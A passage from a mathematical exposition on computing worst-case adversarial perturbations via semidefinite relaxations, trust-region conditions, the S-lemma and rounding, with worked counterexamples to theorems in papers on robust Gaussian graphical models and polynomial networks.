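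Roth and colleagues measured how far real networks depart from linearity. With ordinary training, the error of the linear approximation grew with distance, both in random directions and in the attack direction. The top singular value also rose close to the data, so an attacker could achieve more nearby than the Jacobian at $x$ would suggest. For all training methods, the attack resembled the top singular vector less as the budget grew.

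Networks trained adversarially or with the Jacobian penalty stayed nearly linear up to about the training budget of 1.75. Roth and colleagues conclude that their equivalence holds approximately for budgets of that size, which extend well beyond a single ReLU cell. These networks had already finished robust training. A network is less linear at the start of training, so the equivalence is presumably less accurate then.

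So $\varepsilon\sigma_1(J(x))$ is no certificate unless one can show that the whole perturbation set lies in one cell. A bound that holds at every budget is

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\sigma_1(W_1)\,\sigma_1(W_2)\cdots\sigma_1(W_L),$$

where $W_1,\dots,W_L$ are the weight matrices of the layers. It holds because a ReLU unit never increases the distance between two inputs. Unfortunately it can be very loose. If the first layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 1, and the second multiplies them by 1 and 10, the bound is $100\varepsilon$. No perturbation moves the output by more than $10\varepsilon$, because the direction that the first layer stretches most is the one that the second layer stretches least.

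## What does lifting a perturbation to a matrix do, and when is it exact?

Lifting replaces the vector $\delta$ with a matrix whose entries are variables representing the products $\delta_i\delta_j$. Damage that is quadratic in $\delta$ is linear in these variables.

Suppose the attacker maximises $\delta^\top Q\delta$ over the ball, for some symmetric matrix $Q$. Write $X=\delta\delta^\top$. Then

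$$\delta^\top Q\delta=\sum_{ij}Q_{ij}\delta_i\delta_j=\langle Q,X\rangle,\qquad \|\delta\|_2^2=\sum_i\delta_i^2=\operatorname{tr}X,$$

where $\operatorname{tr}X$, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries (and $\langle Q,X\rangle$ is the trace of $QX$). A matrix has the form $\delta\delta^\top$ exactly when it is positive semidefinite and has rank at most one, meaning at most one non-zero eigenvalue. So the attacker's problem is the same as

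$$\max_X\;\langle Q,X\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad\operatorname{tr}X\le\varepsilon^2,\quad X\succeq0,\quad\operatorname{rank}X\le1.$$

Only the rank condition is non-convex, since the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank two. Without that condition, the problem is a semidefinite program.

For the ball, dropping the rank condition loses nothing. Any feasible $X$ splits into $\sum_k\mu_kz_kz_k^\top$, with eigenvectors $z_k$ of length one and eigenvalues $\mu_k\ge0$ that add up to at most $\varepsilon^2$. If $\lambda_1$, the largest eigenvalue of $Q$, is positive, then

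$$\langle Q,X\rangle=\sum_k\mu_k\,z_k^\top Qz_k\;\le\;\lambda_1\sum_k\mu_k\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\lambda_1 .$$

The matrix $X=\varepsilon^2v_1v_1^\top$, where $v_1$ is the top eigenvector, reaches this bound. It has rank one, so $\varepsilon v_1$ is an optimal attack. When $Q=J^\top J$, this is the singular-vector attack. If $\lambda_1\le0$, the best choice is to leave the input unchanged.

The relaxation is exact here because every feasible $X$ is a weighted average of matrices $\delta\delta^\top$ from allowed perturbations, and a linear function of an average can't exceed its largest value on the matrices being averaged. When several directions are equally good, a solver may return a matrix of rank greater than one, such as $(\varepsilon^2/d)I$ for $Q=I$. Each eigenvector of this matrix with a positive eigenvalue, scaled to length $\varepsilon$, is then an optimal attack.

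### Adding a linear term

The singular-vector theorem failed when the damage had an offset, as in $\|b+J\delta\|_2$. Squaring gives $\|b\|_2^2+2b^\top J\delta+\delta^\top J^\top J\delta$, which has a linear term as well as a quadratic one. The general problem is to maximise $\delta^\top Q\delta+2c^\top\delta$ over the ball. To make both terms linear, we lift the longer vector $(1,\delta)$:

$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}1\\\delta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&\delta^\top\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&\delta^\top\\\delta&X\end{pmatrix},\qquad \delta^\top Q\delta+2c^\top\delta=\left\langle\begin{pmatrix}0&c^\top\\c&Q\end{pmatrix},Y\right\rangle .$$

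The relaxation keeps the conditions $Y\succeq0$, $Y_{11}=1$ and $\operatorname{tr}X\le\varepsilon^2$. Because $Y_{11}=1$, the condition $Y\succeq0$ is equivalent to $X-\delta\delta^\top\succeq0$, so the relaxation weakens the equation $X=\delta\delta^\top$ to a matrix inequality.

Numerical analysts know the original problem as the trust-region problem. Many optimisation methods solve one at every step, because they approximate a function by a quadratic and trust the approximation only within a ball. A perturbation $\delta$ in the ball is a global maximiser exactly when some number $\mu\ge0$ satisfies

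$$(\mu I-Q)\delta=c,\qquad \mu\,(\varepsilon^2-\|\delta\|_2^2)=0,\qquad \mu I-Q\succeq0 .$$

The equation on the left is the same as $Q\delta+c=\mu\delta$, so at a maximiser on the surface of the ball the gradient points straight outwards. The middle condition allows $\delta$ to lie strictly inside the ball only when $\mu=0$. Several points on the surface can satisfy both conditions, and the global maximisers are those with $\mu\ge\lambda_1$.

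To show that the conditions suffice, we add $\mu(\varepsilon^2-\|\delta'\|_2^2)$ to the damage of a perturbation $\delta'$. The sum is concave because $\mu I-Q\succeq0$, and its gradient is zero at $\delta$, so $\delta$ maximises it. The added term is nonnegative in the ball and zero at $\delta$, so no allowed perturbation does more damage than $\delta$.

Finding $\mu$ takes one eigendecomposition and a one-dimensional search. In the eigenvector coordinates of $Q$, the first condition becomes $\delta_i=c_i/(\mu-\lambda_i)$. The length of $\delta$ decreases as $\mu$ increases above $\lambda_1$, so bisection finds the $\mu$ at which the length equals $\varepsilon$. Bisection fails if the length stays below $\varepsilon$ as $\mu$ approaches $\lambda_1$ from above, which can happen when $c$ has no component along the top eigenvectors.

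### An example where the best direction changes

Take the damage $(x+\delta)^\top\Omega(x+\delta)$ with $\Omega=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $x=(0,1)$. Written out, it is

$$2\delta_1^2+(1+\delta_2)^2 .$$

Here $Q=\Omega$ and $c=\Omega x=(0,1)$. The gradient at $x$ points along the second coordinate, and the top eigenvector points along the first. The first trust-region condition is $(\mu-2)\delta_1=0$ and $(\mu-1)\delta_2=1$.

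For budgets $\varepsilon$ up to 1, the solution is $\delta_1=0$ and $\delta_2=\varepsilon$, so the attacker follows the gradient, and $\mu=1+1/\varepsilon\ge2$. For budgets above 1, the same solution would require $\mu<2$, which violates the last condition. In that case $\mu$ stays at 2, $\delta_2$ stays at 1, and the rest of the budget goes into the first coordinate.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Best attack | $\mu$ | Damage | Gradient direction alone | Top eigenvector alone |
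|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $(0,\,0.5)$ | 3 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 1 | $(0,\,1)$ | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | $(\pm\sqrt3,\,1)$ | 2 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | $(\pm\sqrt{99},\,1)$ | 2 | 202 | 121 | 201 |

At $\varepsilon=2$, neither direction alone is optimal. Gradient ascent from the clean input ends at $(0,2)$ with damage 9, because the first component of the gradient is $4\delta_1$ and stays at zero. On the surface of the ball, $(0,2)$ is a local minimum of the damage, so a small random change to the first coordinate is enough for gradient ascent to escape it.

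### The S-lemma

The S-lemma, also called the S-procedure, is a theorem on pairs of quadratic functions that guarantees a suitable $\mu$ exists. *Adversarial Training of Polynomial and ReLU Activation Networks via Convex Optimization* (Kuelbs, Lall and Pilanci, 2024) states it for quadratics $f$ and $g$ that need not be convex. Assume that $g(\delta)<0$ for at least one $\delta$. Then $f(\delta)\le0$ wherever $g(\delta)\le0$ if and only if there is a $\mu\ge0$ with $f(\delta)\le\mu\,g(\delta)$ for every $\delta$.

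If $f\le\mu g$ everywhere, then clearly $f$ can't be positive where $g$ isn't. Conversely, if $f$ is never positive where $g$ isn't, then some $\mu$ satisfies $f\le\mu g$ everywhere, so the implication always has this simple proof when it is true.

For the attacker's problem, let $g(\delta)=\|\delta\|_2^2-\varepsilon^2$ and let $f$ be the damage minus some level $t$. The damage then stays below $t$ on the whole ball exactly when it is at most $t+\mu(\|\delta\|_2^2-\varepsilon^2)$ everywhere. In the example, $\varepsilon=2$, $t=10$ and $\mu=2$ give

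$$2\delta_1^2+(1+\delta_2)^2=10+2\,(\|\delta\|_2^2-4)-(\delta_2-1)^2 .$$

Inside the ball, the last two terms are at most zero, so this identity is a certificate, checkable by hand, that the damage is at most 10. The damage equals 10 only where both terms vanish, which is at $(\pm\sqrt3,1)$. Finding the smallest bound $t$ that has such a certificate is itself a semidefinite program, the dual of the lifted problem. The S-lemma implies that the two programs have the same optimal value.

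### Gaussian graphical models and a missing inverse

The damage in the example comes from fitting a Gaussian graphical model, which describes a set of jointly Gaussian variables by their precision matrix $\Omega$, the inverse of the covariance matrix. A zero entry in $\Omega$ means that the two corresponding variables are independent given all the others. Fitting the model means minimising $-\log\det\Omega$ plus the average of $x^\top\Omega x$ over the samples, usually with a penalty that favours zeros in $\Omega$. An attacker who changes the samples can affect only the average term.

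Maurya and colleagues train such models against the worst perturbation of each sample. For the Euclidean budget, their Theorem 7 gives it as

$$\delta^\star=(\mu^\star I-\Omega)^{-1}\Omega x,$$

where $\mu^\star$ solves a one-dimensional problem under the constraint $\mu I-\Omega\succeq0$. The constraint allows $\mu^\star=\lambda_1$, and at that value the inverse does not exist. This is what happens in the example at $\varepsilon=2$, where $\mu^\star=2$ and $\mu^\star I-\Omega=\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$. If we let $\mu$ approach 2 from above, the formula tends to $(0,1)$. That perturbation uses half the budget and does damage of 4, where 10 is possible. At $x=0$ the formula gives no perturbation at all, although $\varepsilon v_1$ does damage of $\varepsilon^2\lambda_1$.

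In this situation, which numerical analysts call the hard case, the optimal value of the one-dimensional problem still gives the right worst-case damage. To recover the attack, one takes the shortest $\delta$ that solves $(\lambda_1I-\Omega)\delta=\Omega x$ and adds a multiple of $v_1$ that uses up the budget. The hard case arises only when $x$ is exactly perpendicular to the top eigenvectors, which will be rare in real data, but nearby inputs cause numerical trouble. With $x=(0.001,\,1)$ and $\varepsilon=2$, the right multiplier is about 2.00115, and an error of 0.001 in it can reduce the damage from 10.0 to 5.7.

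Maurya and colleagues tried the method on gene-expression data for 171 genes, training on 590 breast-cancer samples and testing on 590 ovarian-cancer samples. The test log-likelihood was $-7984.8$ after ordinary training, $-7980.6$ with random perturbations, $-7406.1$ with worst-case Euclidean perturbations and $-3571.9$ with the box version of the method. The gain over random perturbations suggests that the direction of the perturbation matters, though this is only one pair of datasets.

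### Why two constraints force rank one

Alexander Barvinok in 1995 and Gábor Pataki in 1998 proved a general bound on the rank of solutions. If a semidefinite program with $m$ linear constraints has an optimal solution, it has one whose rank $r$ satisfies

$$\frac{r(r+1)}2\le m .$$

The proof is a counting argument. We write an optimal $Y$ of rank $r$ as $VV^\top$, where $V$ has $r$ columns, and consider the matrices $V(I+sM)V^\top$ for a symmetric $r\times r$ matrix $M$ and a number $s$. $M$ has $r(r+1)/2$ free entries, and keeping all the constraints at their current values imposes $m$ linear equations on them. If $r(r+1)/2 > m$, some non-zero $M$ satisfies all the equations. The new matrix is then feasible for small $s$ of either sign, so the objective must stay constant as $s$ varies, because otherwise one sign of $s$ would improve on the optimum. We can therefore increase or decrease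 $s$ until an eigenvalue of $I+sM$ reaches zero, which lowers the rank. Repeating this step gives an optimal solution with $r(r+1)/2 \le m$.

The lifted trust-region problem has $m=2$ constraints, one on the corner entry and one on the trace. An extreme point of rank two or higher would need $m\ge3$, so there is a rank-one optimal solution, which gives a perturbation that achieves the relaxation's optimum. This holds for every $Q$ and $c$.

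A solver need not return the rank-one solution, however. In the example at $\varepsilon=2$, both best attacks lift to optimal matrices, and so their average is optimal too:

$$Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&3&0\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Interior-point solvers, the standard kind, tend towards the middle of the set of optimal solutions, which is this matrix. Its first column suggests the perturbation $(0,1)$, the same poor attack as before. (Maurya and colleagues read the attack off such a column in their program for the box, where the same thing can happen.)

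The optimal attacks can be recovered by rotating the vectors $p=(1,0,1)$ and $q=(0,\sqrt3,0)$ in the decomposition $Y=pp^\top+qq^\top$. The vector $p$ represents a perturbation below the budget, but $q$ doesn't correspond to any perturbation because its first entry is 0 and can't be rescaled to 1. Replacing them with $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt2$ leaves $Y$ unchanged. Rescaled to start with 1, the new vectors are $(1,\sqrt3,1)$ and $(1,-\sqrt3,1)$, whose last two entries give the two optimal attacks. Jos Sturm and Shuzhong Zhang showed in 2003 that this kind of splitting always works for a single quadratic constraint.

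A third constraint can make the relaxation inexact. Suppose an attacker can change one pixel by $\delta$ with $|\delta|\le1$, and the valid range of brightness also requires $\delta\le0.5$. If the damage is $\delta^2+\delta$, its maximum on the interval from $-1$ to $0.5$ is 0.75. The lifted problem maximises $X+\delta$ subject to $X\le1$, $\delta\le0.5$ and $X\ge\delta^2$. Its maximum is 1.5, at $X=1$ and $\delta=0.5$, where the matrix has rank two. With a separate limit on each of $d$ coordinates, the theorem guarantees only a solution of rank at most roughly $\sqrt{2d}$.

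### Training polynomial networks exactly

The S-lemma can certify a neural network exactly if the network's output is a quadratic function of its input. Kuelbs and colleagues study networks with one hidden layer whose units apply $\sigma(z)=0.09z^2+0.5z+0.47$, a quadratic chosen to resemble a ReLU. The output $f(x)=\sum_j\alpha_j\sigma(u_j^\top x)$ is quadratic in $x$ for any number of units, so attacking such a network within a ball is a trust-region problem. Kuelbs and colleagues can also compute the exact distance from an input to the decision boundary.

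With two classes and a label $y=\pm1$, the network is right when $yf(x)>0$. Write $yf(x+\delta)=\delta^\top Q\delta+g^\top\delta+h$. By the S-lemma, this score stays at or above $w$ for every $\delta$ of length at most $r$ exactly when some $\lambda\ge0$ satisfies

$$\begin{pmatrix}\lambda I+Q&\tfrac12g\\\tfrac12g^\top&h-\lambda r^2-w\end{pmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

During training, the weights are also unknown, and $Q$, $g$ and $h$ contain products of them. Kuelbs and colleagues therefore lift the weights too, collecting these products in two positive semidefinite matrices, one for units with positive output weights and one for units with negative ones. Since $Q$, $g$ and $h$ are linear in these matrices, adversarial training becomes a single semidefinite program with a condition like the one above for each training example.

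They prove that this program has the same optimum as the original non-convex training problem, as long as the number of hidden units is at least the sum of the two matrices' ranks. With $d$ inputs, $2(d+1)$ units are always enough. The proof needs input weights $u_j$ of length one and a penalty on $\sum_j|\alpha_j|$. Splitting each matrix into rank-one pieces with the right lengths, much as in the rotation above, recovers the weights.

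The exactness result applies to Euclidean attacks, but the experiments used box attacks. On the Wisconsin breast-cancer data, Kuelbs and colleagues trained a network with $r=1.5$ and attacked it with the Fast Gradient Sign Method. When the attack changed each feature by 0.9, the network's accuracy was 76%, compared with 15% for a network trained in the ordinary way. Both had 99% accuracy on clean data. With nine features, this attack has Euclidean length 2.7, well outside the ball used in training. The result suggests some robustness beyond what the method guarantees, though only against a one-step attack.

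Increasing $r$ eventually stops helping. Above about $r = 2.3$, the balls around examples of different classes overlap so much that the network predicts the majority class for every input.

For images, Kuelbs and colleagues replaced the last two layers of a trained ResNet-18 with a polynomial network, which they trained on 1% of CIFAR-10. Under box attacks of size 8/255, accuracy was 31%, compared with 17% for the standard network. Clean accuracy was 93%, compared with 94% for the standard network. The training ball surrounds the features that enter the new layers. A small change to the image can move those features a long way, so the method does not certify robustness to changes in the image. They also used a standard gradient optimiser for this network instead of an exact solver.

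### The matrix as a second moment

The matrix $X$ can also be interpreted without a rank condition. Suppose the attacker chooses $\delta$ at random, and let $X=\mathbb E[\delta\delta^\top]$ be its second moment. The matrices that arise this way are exactly the positive semidefinite ones. The expected damage is $\langle Q,X\rangle$, and the mean squared length of $\delta$ is $\operatorname{tr}X$. The lifted problem is therefore equivalent to letting the attacker randomise and meet the budget only on average.

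With a linear term, the first column of $Y$ holds the mean of $\delta$, and $X-\delta\delta^\top$ is its covariance. The two-attack average above corresponds to choosing $\sqrt3$ or $-\sqrt3$ with equal probability. The pixel example corresponds to a $\delta$ with mean 0.5 and mean square 1, such as $1.37$ or $-0.37$ with equal probability. The larger value breaks both limits, but the relaxation allows it because the limits only have to hold on average.

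For quadratic damage to one input under a Euclidean budget, an attacker who randomises therefore does no better than one who picks a single perturbation. This need not hold for other kinds of damage. Suppose the loss is near 0 for perturbations shorter than 1 and near 1 for all others, and the mean squared length may be at most 0.5. Any fixed perturbation within this budget is shorter than 1, so its loss is near 0. A random perturbation that has length 1 half the time and is zero otherwise also meets the budget, but its expected loss is about 0.5.

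Zhu, Wu and Xie (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations*, analyse randomising attackers for general losses that grow at most quadratically. The inputs are matrices, such as electricity demand by region and hour, and the budget limits the mean squared Frobenius norm of the perturbation $Z$ over all inputs. They prove that the worst-case expected loss equals

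$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^2+\mathbb E\,\max_Z\big[f(Z)-\lambda\|Z\|_F^2\big]\Big\},$$

where $f$ is the loss of an individual input. (If the maximum does not exist, its least upper bound takes its place.) The multiplier $\lambda$ acts as a price per unit of squared length. A worst-case attacker uses only perturbations that are optimal at this price, and spends the whole budget if the price is positive. When several perturbations tie, the attacker may have to randomise among them to hit the budget exactly.

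The main question in the paper is what an attacker loses by using only a few fixed row and column patterns for all inputs. Let $L$ bound the second derivatives of $f$, and suppose the optimal price exceeds $L/2$. Each input then has a unique worst perturbation. Let $a$ be the root-mean-square length of what is left of these perturbations after projection onto the permitted patterns. Zhu and colleagues show that the loss of risk, $\Delta$, satisfies

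$$(2\lambda-L)\,\varepsilon(\varepsilon-a)\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;(2\lambda+L)\,\varepsilon(\varepsilon-a).$$

So the restriction causes no loss exactly when the permitted patterns contain all the worst perturbations. We can test the bounds on the example at $\varepsilon=0.5$, where $\lambda=3$ and $L=4$. Restricting the attacker to the first coordinate gives $a=0$, so the loss should lie between 0.5 and 2.5. The table gives a loss of $2.25-1.5=0.75$.

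For a quadratic like the one in the example, a multiplier above $L/2$ means $\mu>\lambda_1$, so the assumption excludes the hard case. In the example, the assumption holds for all budgets below 1, but the simpler condition that Zhu and colleagues give for checking it in advance guarantees it only for budgets below 0.25.

They also consider a stricter budget, $\mathbb E[zz^\top]\preceq B$, where $z$ lists the entries of $Z$ and the matrix $B$ limits every linear combination of entries. The best patterns may then differ from the ones that affect the loss. Suppose the loss is $z_1^2$ and $B$ has rows $(1,0.5)$ and $(0.5,1)$. An attacker who may move only $z_1$ can achieve an expected loss of at most 0.75, because a larger movement would violate the budget for some combination of $z_1$ and $z_2$. Moving both along $(1,0.5)$, which is $B$ times the direction that affects the loss, achieves 1,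 the maximum under this budget.

To compute worst cases, Zhu and colleagues add a term that makes the objective concave and run projected gradient ascent on it. Each step gives an interval guaranteed to contain the worst-case risk of the restricted attacker. In the example at $\varepsilon=2$, with no restriction on the patterns, the corrected objective is $10-(\delta_2-1)^2$. Starting from zero, the algorithm would converge to $(0,1)$ and give the interval from 4 to 10. The upper end equals the worst-case risk, but the attack again leaves out the top eigenvector.

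### Budgets per sample and on average

The difference between a budget for each sample and an average budget affects a recent result on Gaussian graphical models. Xie (2026), in *Adversarially Perturbed Precision Matrix Estimation*, considers the same Euclidean attack on each sample as Maurya and colleagues, without the penalty that favours zeros. Xie replaces the average worst-case damage by

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^\top\Omega x_i+\lambda\varepsilon^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i^\top\Omega(\lambda I-\Omega)^{-1}\Omega x_i$$

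and minimises over $\lambda$ and $\Omega$ together. This is a convex problem with an equivalent semidefinite form, so training no longer has to alternate between attacking and fitting. Xie's theorems state that it is equivalent to the per-sample problem. They also equate it with a 2022 estimator by Nguyen and colleagues, which protects against shifts of the whole data distribution within a given Wasserstein distance (a measure of how far probability mass has to move).

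The claimed equivalence with the per-sample attack seems to be wrong in general. The formula has a single $\lambda$ for all samples, whereas the trust-region conditions give each sample its own. A single $\lambda$ corresponds to a shared budget, which lets the attacker perturb some samples more than others. For example, with one variable, $\Omega=1$, $\varepsilon=1$ and the samples 1 and 3, an attacker who may move each sample by 1 produces average damage $(2^2+4^2)/2=10$. The formula gives $(\sqrt5+1)^2\approx10.47$, which an attacker with a shared budget can achieve. The formula also leads to a fitted precision of 0.095 instead of 0.1.

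The estimator of Nguyen and colleagues corresponds to an attacker with an average budget. When each sample has its own budget, the formula is only an upper bound, but giving each sample its own $\lambda_i$ makes it exact and keeps the problem convex.

Xie's analysis of small budgets does treat the samples separately. The worst-case damage exceeds the ordinary average of $x^\top\Omega x$ by

$$2\varepsilon\,\mathbb E\|\Omega x\|_2+\varepsilon^2\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{x^\top\Omega^3x}{x^\top\Omega^2x}\right]$$

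plus terms smaller than $\varepsilon^2$. With an average budget, the first term would contain $\sqrt{\mathbb E\|\Omega x\|_2^2}$ instead, which is about 25% larger for a single Gaussian variable. The fraction in the second term is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of $\Omega$ with more weight on the large ones, so training against the attack shrinks those most. For the example, the expansion gives $1+2\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2$, the damage of the gradient attack. It is exact up to $\varepsilon=1$ and too low beyond.

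Xie uses the expansion to work out how fast the budget $\varepsilon$ should shrink as the number of samples $n$ grows. If $\varepsilon$ falls faster than $1/\sqrt n$, the bias from training against the attack becomes negligible next to the sampling error. If it falls at exactly that rate, the two are of the same order, and if it falls more slowly, the bias dominates. The paper's numerical experiments cover only a version for box attacks, so they don't show how the Euclidean estimator performs in practice.

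## What happens when every coordinate has its own limit?

Over the box, the lifted problem can overestimate the worst damage. Each condition $|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$ becomes $X_{ii}\le\varepsilon^2$, so $d$ limits on the diagonal replace the single limit on the trace:

$$\max_X\;\langle Q,X\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad X_{ii}\le\varepsilon^2\ \text{for each }i,\qquad X\succeq0 .$$

With this many constraints, the rank theorem no longer guarantees a rank-one solution. For an image of 784 pixels, it guarantees only a solution of rank at most 39, since $39\cdot40/2=780\le 784$. The optimum scales with $\varepsilon^2$, so we can set $\varepsilon=1$.

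The entries of any positive semidefinite matrix $X$ are inner products, $X_{ij}=\langle u_i,u_j\rangle$, of some vectors $u_1,\dots,u_d$. The condition $X_{ii}\le1$ means that each $u_i$ has length at most one. The relaxation therefore replaces the attacker's number between $-1$ and $1$ for each coordinate with a vector of length at most one, in up to $d$ dimensions. An actual attack is the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line.

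### Maximum cut on a triangle

Maximum cut, the node-splitting problem that makes box attacks NP-hard, corresponds to a particular $Q$. Put the number of links at node $i$ in $Q_{ii}$, and $-1$ in $Q_{ij}$ for each link between $i$ and $j$. For signs $s_i=\pm1$,

$$s^\top Qs=\sum_{\text{links }ij}(s_i-s_j)^2=4\times(\text{number of links cut}).$$

*Approximating the Little Grothendieck Problem over the Orthogonal and Unitary Groups* (2013) traces the semidefinite program above to Michel Goemans and David Williamson, who introduced it for maximum cut in 1995.

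With one or two coordinates, the rank theorem still gives a rank-one solution, so the smallest possible gap needs three. Take three nodes that are all linked to each other:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1&-1\\-1&2&-1\\-1&-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad s^\top Qs=9-(s_1+s_2+s_3)^2 .$$

A sum of three signs is odd, so its square is at least 1 and the best attack achieves 8. For three unit vectors, the same calculation gives $9-\|u_1+u_2+u_3\|_2^2$. Vectors at 120 degrees to each other sum to zero, so the SDP's optimal value is 9. The corresponding solution matrix has rank two, with ones on the diagonal and $\cos 120^\circ=-\tfrac12$ everywhere else. The SDP achieves a higher value because the objective increases when pairs of coordinates have opposite signs. At least two of any three signs must be equal, but the relaxation allows every pair of vectors to have a negative inner product.

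Adding a constraint removes this particular gap. Any three signs satisfy $s_1s_2+s_1s_3+s_2s_3\ge-1$, whereas the arrows at 120 degrees give $-1.5$. Imposing this inequality on $X$ lowers the bound to 8. For 784 pixels, however, there are about 320 million such inequalities, counting the versions with some signs flipped, and even imposing all of them does not make the relaxation exact for every instance.

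The SDP is exact for $Q=\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. The damage $4\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2$ equals 5 at every corner, and the SDP value cannot exceed 5 because $4X_{11}+X_{22}\le5$. The ball that encloses the box has radius $\sqrt2$ and would give a bound of 8. The SDP is also exact whenever flipping the signs of some coordinates makes all off-diagonal entries of $Q$ non-negative, because every entry then contributes its full absolute value at a single corner. For the matrix $A$ of the earlier sections, $A^\top A$ has this property. The SDP gives 90, and its square root is the $9.49$ in the table of operator norms.

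As with the ball, a solver may return a solution of higher rank even when the bound is exact. For $\mathrm{diag}(4,1)$, the identity matrix is one such solution.

### Rounding the arrows to an attack

To obtain a perturbation from the arrows, one can cut the space with a random plane through the origin and give each coordinate a sign according to the side its arrow is on. In detail:

1. Solve the SDP and factor the solution as $X=UU^\top$. Row $i$ of $U$ is the arrow $u_i$.
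2. Draw a vector $g$ whose entries are independent standard Gaussian numbers.
3. Set $\delta_i=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\langle u_i,g\rangle$.
4. Compute the damage of $\delta$. Repeat from step 2 and keep the best perturbation.

If the damage has a linear term, the lifted matrix $Y$ also has a vector $u_0$ for the constant 1. One then multiplies every $\delta_i$ by $\mathrm{sign}\langle u_0,g\rangle$ so that the constant stays 1.

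In the triangle example, any line through the origin leaves two arrows on one side and one on the other. Every draw of $g$ therefore gives an optimal attack with damage 8, although no attack achieves the SDP value of 9.

### The factor $\pi/2$

For positive semidefinite $Q$, the SDP value is at most $\pi/2\approx1.571$ times the damage of the best attack. Nesterov proved this in 1998, and Gasnikov and colleagues call it the $\pi/2$ theorem. *Approximate kernel clustering* (2008) credits Rietz with showing earlier that the gap is $\pi/2$.

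The proof analyses the rounding procedure. Since $Q_{ii}\ge0$, we may assume that all arrows have length one. A random plane separates two arrows at angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$, so the expected product of their signs is

$$\mathbb E[s_is_j]=1-\frac{2\theta}{\pi}=\frac2\pi\arcsin\langle u_i,u_j\rangle .$$

Let $\arcsin[X]$ be the matrix that results from applying the arcsine to each entry of $X$. The power series $\arcsin t=t+t^3/6+3t^5/40+\dots$ has no negative coefficients, and the entrywise product of positive semidefinite matrices is again positive semidefinite. Hence $\arcsin[X]-X\succeq0$. As $Q\succeq0$ too, the inner product of the two is non-negative, and

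$$\mathbb E[s^\top Qs]=\frac2\pi\langle Q,\arcsin[X]\rangle\;\ge\;\frac2\pi\langle Q,X\rangle .$$

Some outcome is at least as good as the average, so the best attack achieves at least $2/\pi\approx64\%$ of the SDP value. The square root of the SDP value therefore overestimates the largest displacement $\|J\delta\|_2$ by at most about 25%.

For maximum cut, Goemans and Williamson proved a better constant, because each edge contributes separately to the objective. A random hyperplane cuts an edge with probability $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors assigned to its endpoints. The edge contributes $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ to the SDP objective, and the ratio of the probability to this contribution is never below 0.878.

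For general positive semidefinite matrices, the constant $\pi/2$ cannot be improved. An example that shows this has $n$ points $p_1,\dots,p_n$ spread evenly over the unit sphere in $k$ dimensions, with $Q_{ij}=\langle p_i,p_j\rangle$. Taking the points themselves as the arrows in the SDP gives a value of $\sum_{ij}\langle p_i,p_j\rangle^2\approx n^2/k$. The best attack maximises $\|\sum_is_ip_i\|_2^2$ by flipping all points into one half of the sphere, which gives about $n^2m^2$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of one coordinate on the sphere. The ratio is 1.23 on the circle, 1.33 on the ordinary sphere and 1.49 for $k=10$, and it approaches $\pi/2$ as $k$ grows. The triangle belongs to this family, because three evenly spaced points on a half-circle give half its matrix $Q$, up to the sign of one coordinate.

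Other polynomial-time methods probably can't beat $2/\pi$ by a fixed amount. *The positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem with rank constraint* (2009) cites a theorem of Subhash Khot and Assaf Naor that rules this out if the unique games conjecture holds. The conjecture is a widely used but unproven assumption about the hardness of certain constraint problems. *A sub-constant improvement in approximating the positive semidefinite Grothendieck problem* (2014) uses the rank theorem to raise the guaranteed share to $2/\pi$ plus a term of order $1/\sqrt n$, a gain that shrinks toward zero as $n$ grows. These are all worst-case results, and the gap on a given network's matrix may be much smaller.

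### Reading the attack off a column

Maurya and colleagues use the diagonal-constrained SDP for box attacks on Gaussian graphical models, where the damage is $(x+\delta)^\top\Omega(x+\delta)$. They claim in Theorem 8 that the last column of the optimal $Y$, which corresponds to the constant in their ordering, gives the worst perturbation. Their proof lifts the problem but never restores the rank condition, and the theorem is false without it.

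The triangle supplies a counterexample with two variables. Let

$$\Omega=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad x=(-1,-1),\qquad\varepsilon=1 .$$

The arrows for $\delta_1$, $\delta_2$ and the constant now correspond to the three nodes. The SDP's only solution places the arrows 120 degrees apart, so a better solver would not help.

| Method | Perturbation | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | $(0,0)$ | 2 |
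| Last column of $Y$ | $(-0.5,-0.5)$ | 4.5 |
| Sign of the gradient | $(-1,-1)$ | 8 |
| Random-plane rounding | $(-1,-1)$, $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$ | 8 |
| SDP value | none attains it | 9 |

No allowed perturbation causes damage greater than 8. The column gives little more than half of that. The one-step gradient attack finds an optimal attack without an SDP.

For a positive definite $\Omega$, the column $\delta$ is an optimal attack exactly when $Y$ has rank one. If $Y$ has rank one, it is the lift of $\delta$, so $\delta$ attains the SDP value. Conversely, an optimal $\delta$ must be a corner of the box because the damage is strictly convex. Then $\delta_i^2=\varepsilon^2\ge X_{ii}$, so the positive semidefinite matrix $X-\delta\delta^\top$ has no positive diagonal entry. It must therefore be zero, so $Y$ has rank one.

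Part of the method still works. The SDP value is a valid upper bound, and the factor $\pi/2$ applies to it because the total damage is a positive semidefinite form in $(\delta,1)$. The column always lies inside the box, so Maurya and colleagues trained on allowed perturbations, though not necessarily the worst ones. On the gene-expression data, their method gave a test log-likelihood of $-3571.9$, against $-7810.7$ for random perturbations in the box. This is evidence that the column is a useful training perturbation, whether or not it is optimal. Rounding $Y$ with random planes would take little more computation and comes with a guarantee.

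### Bilinear damage and Grothendieck's constant

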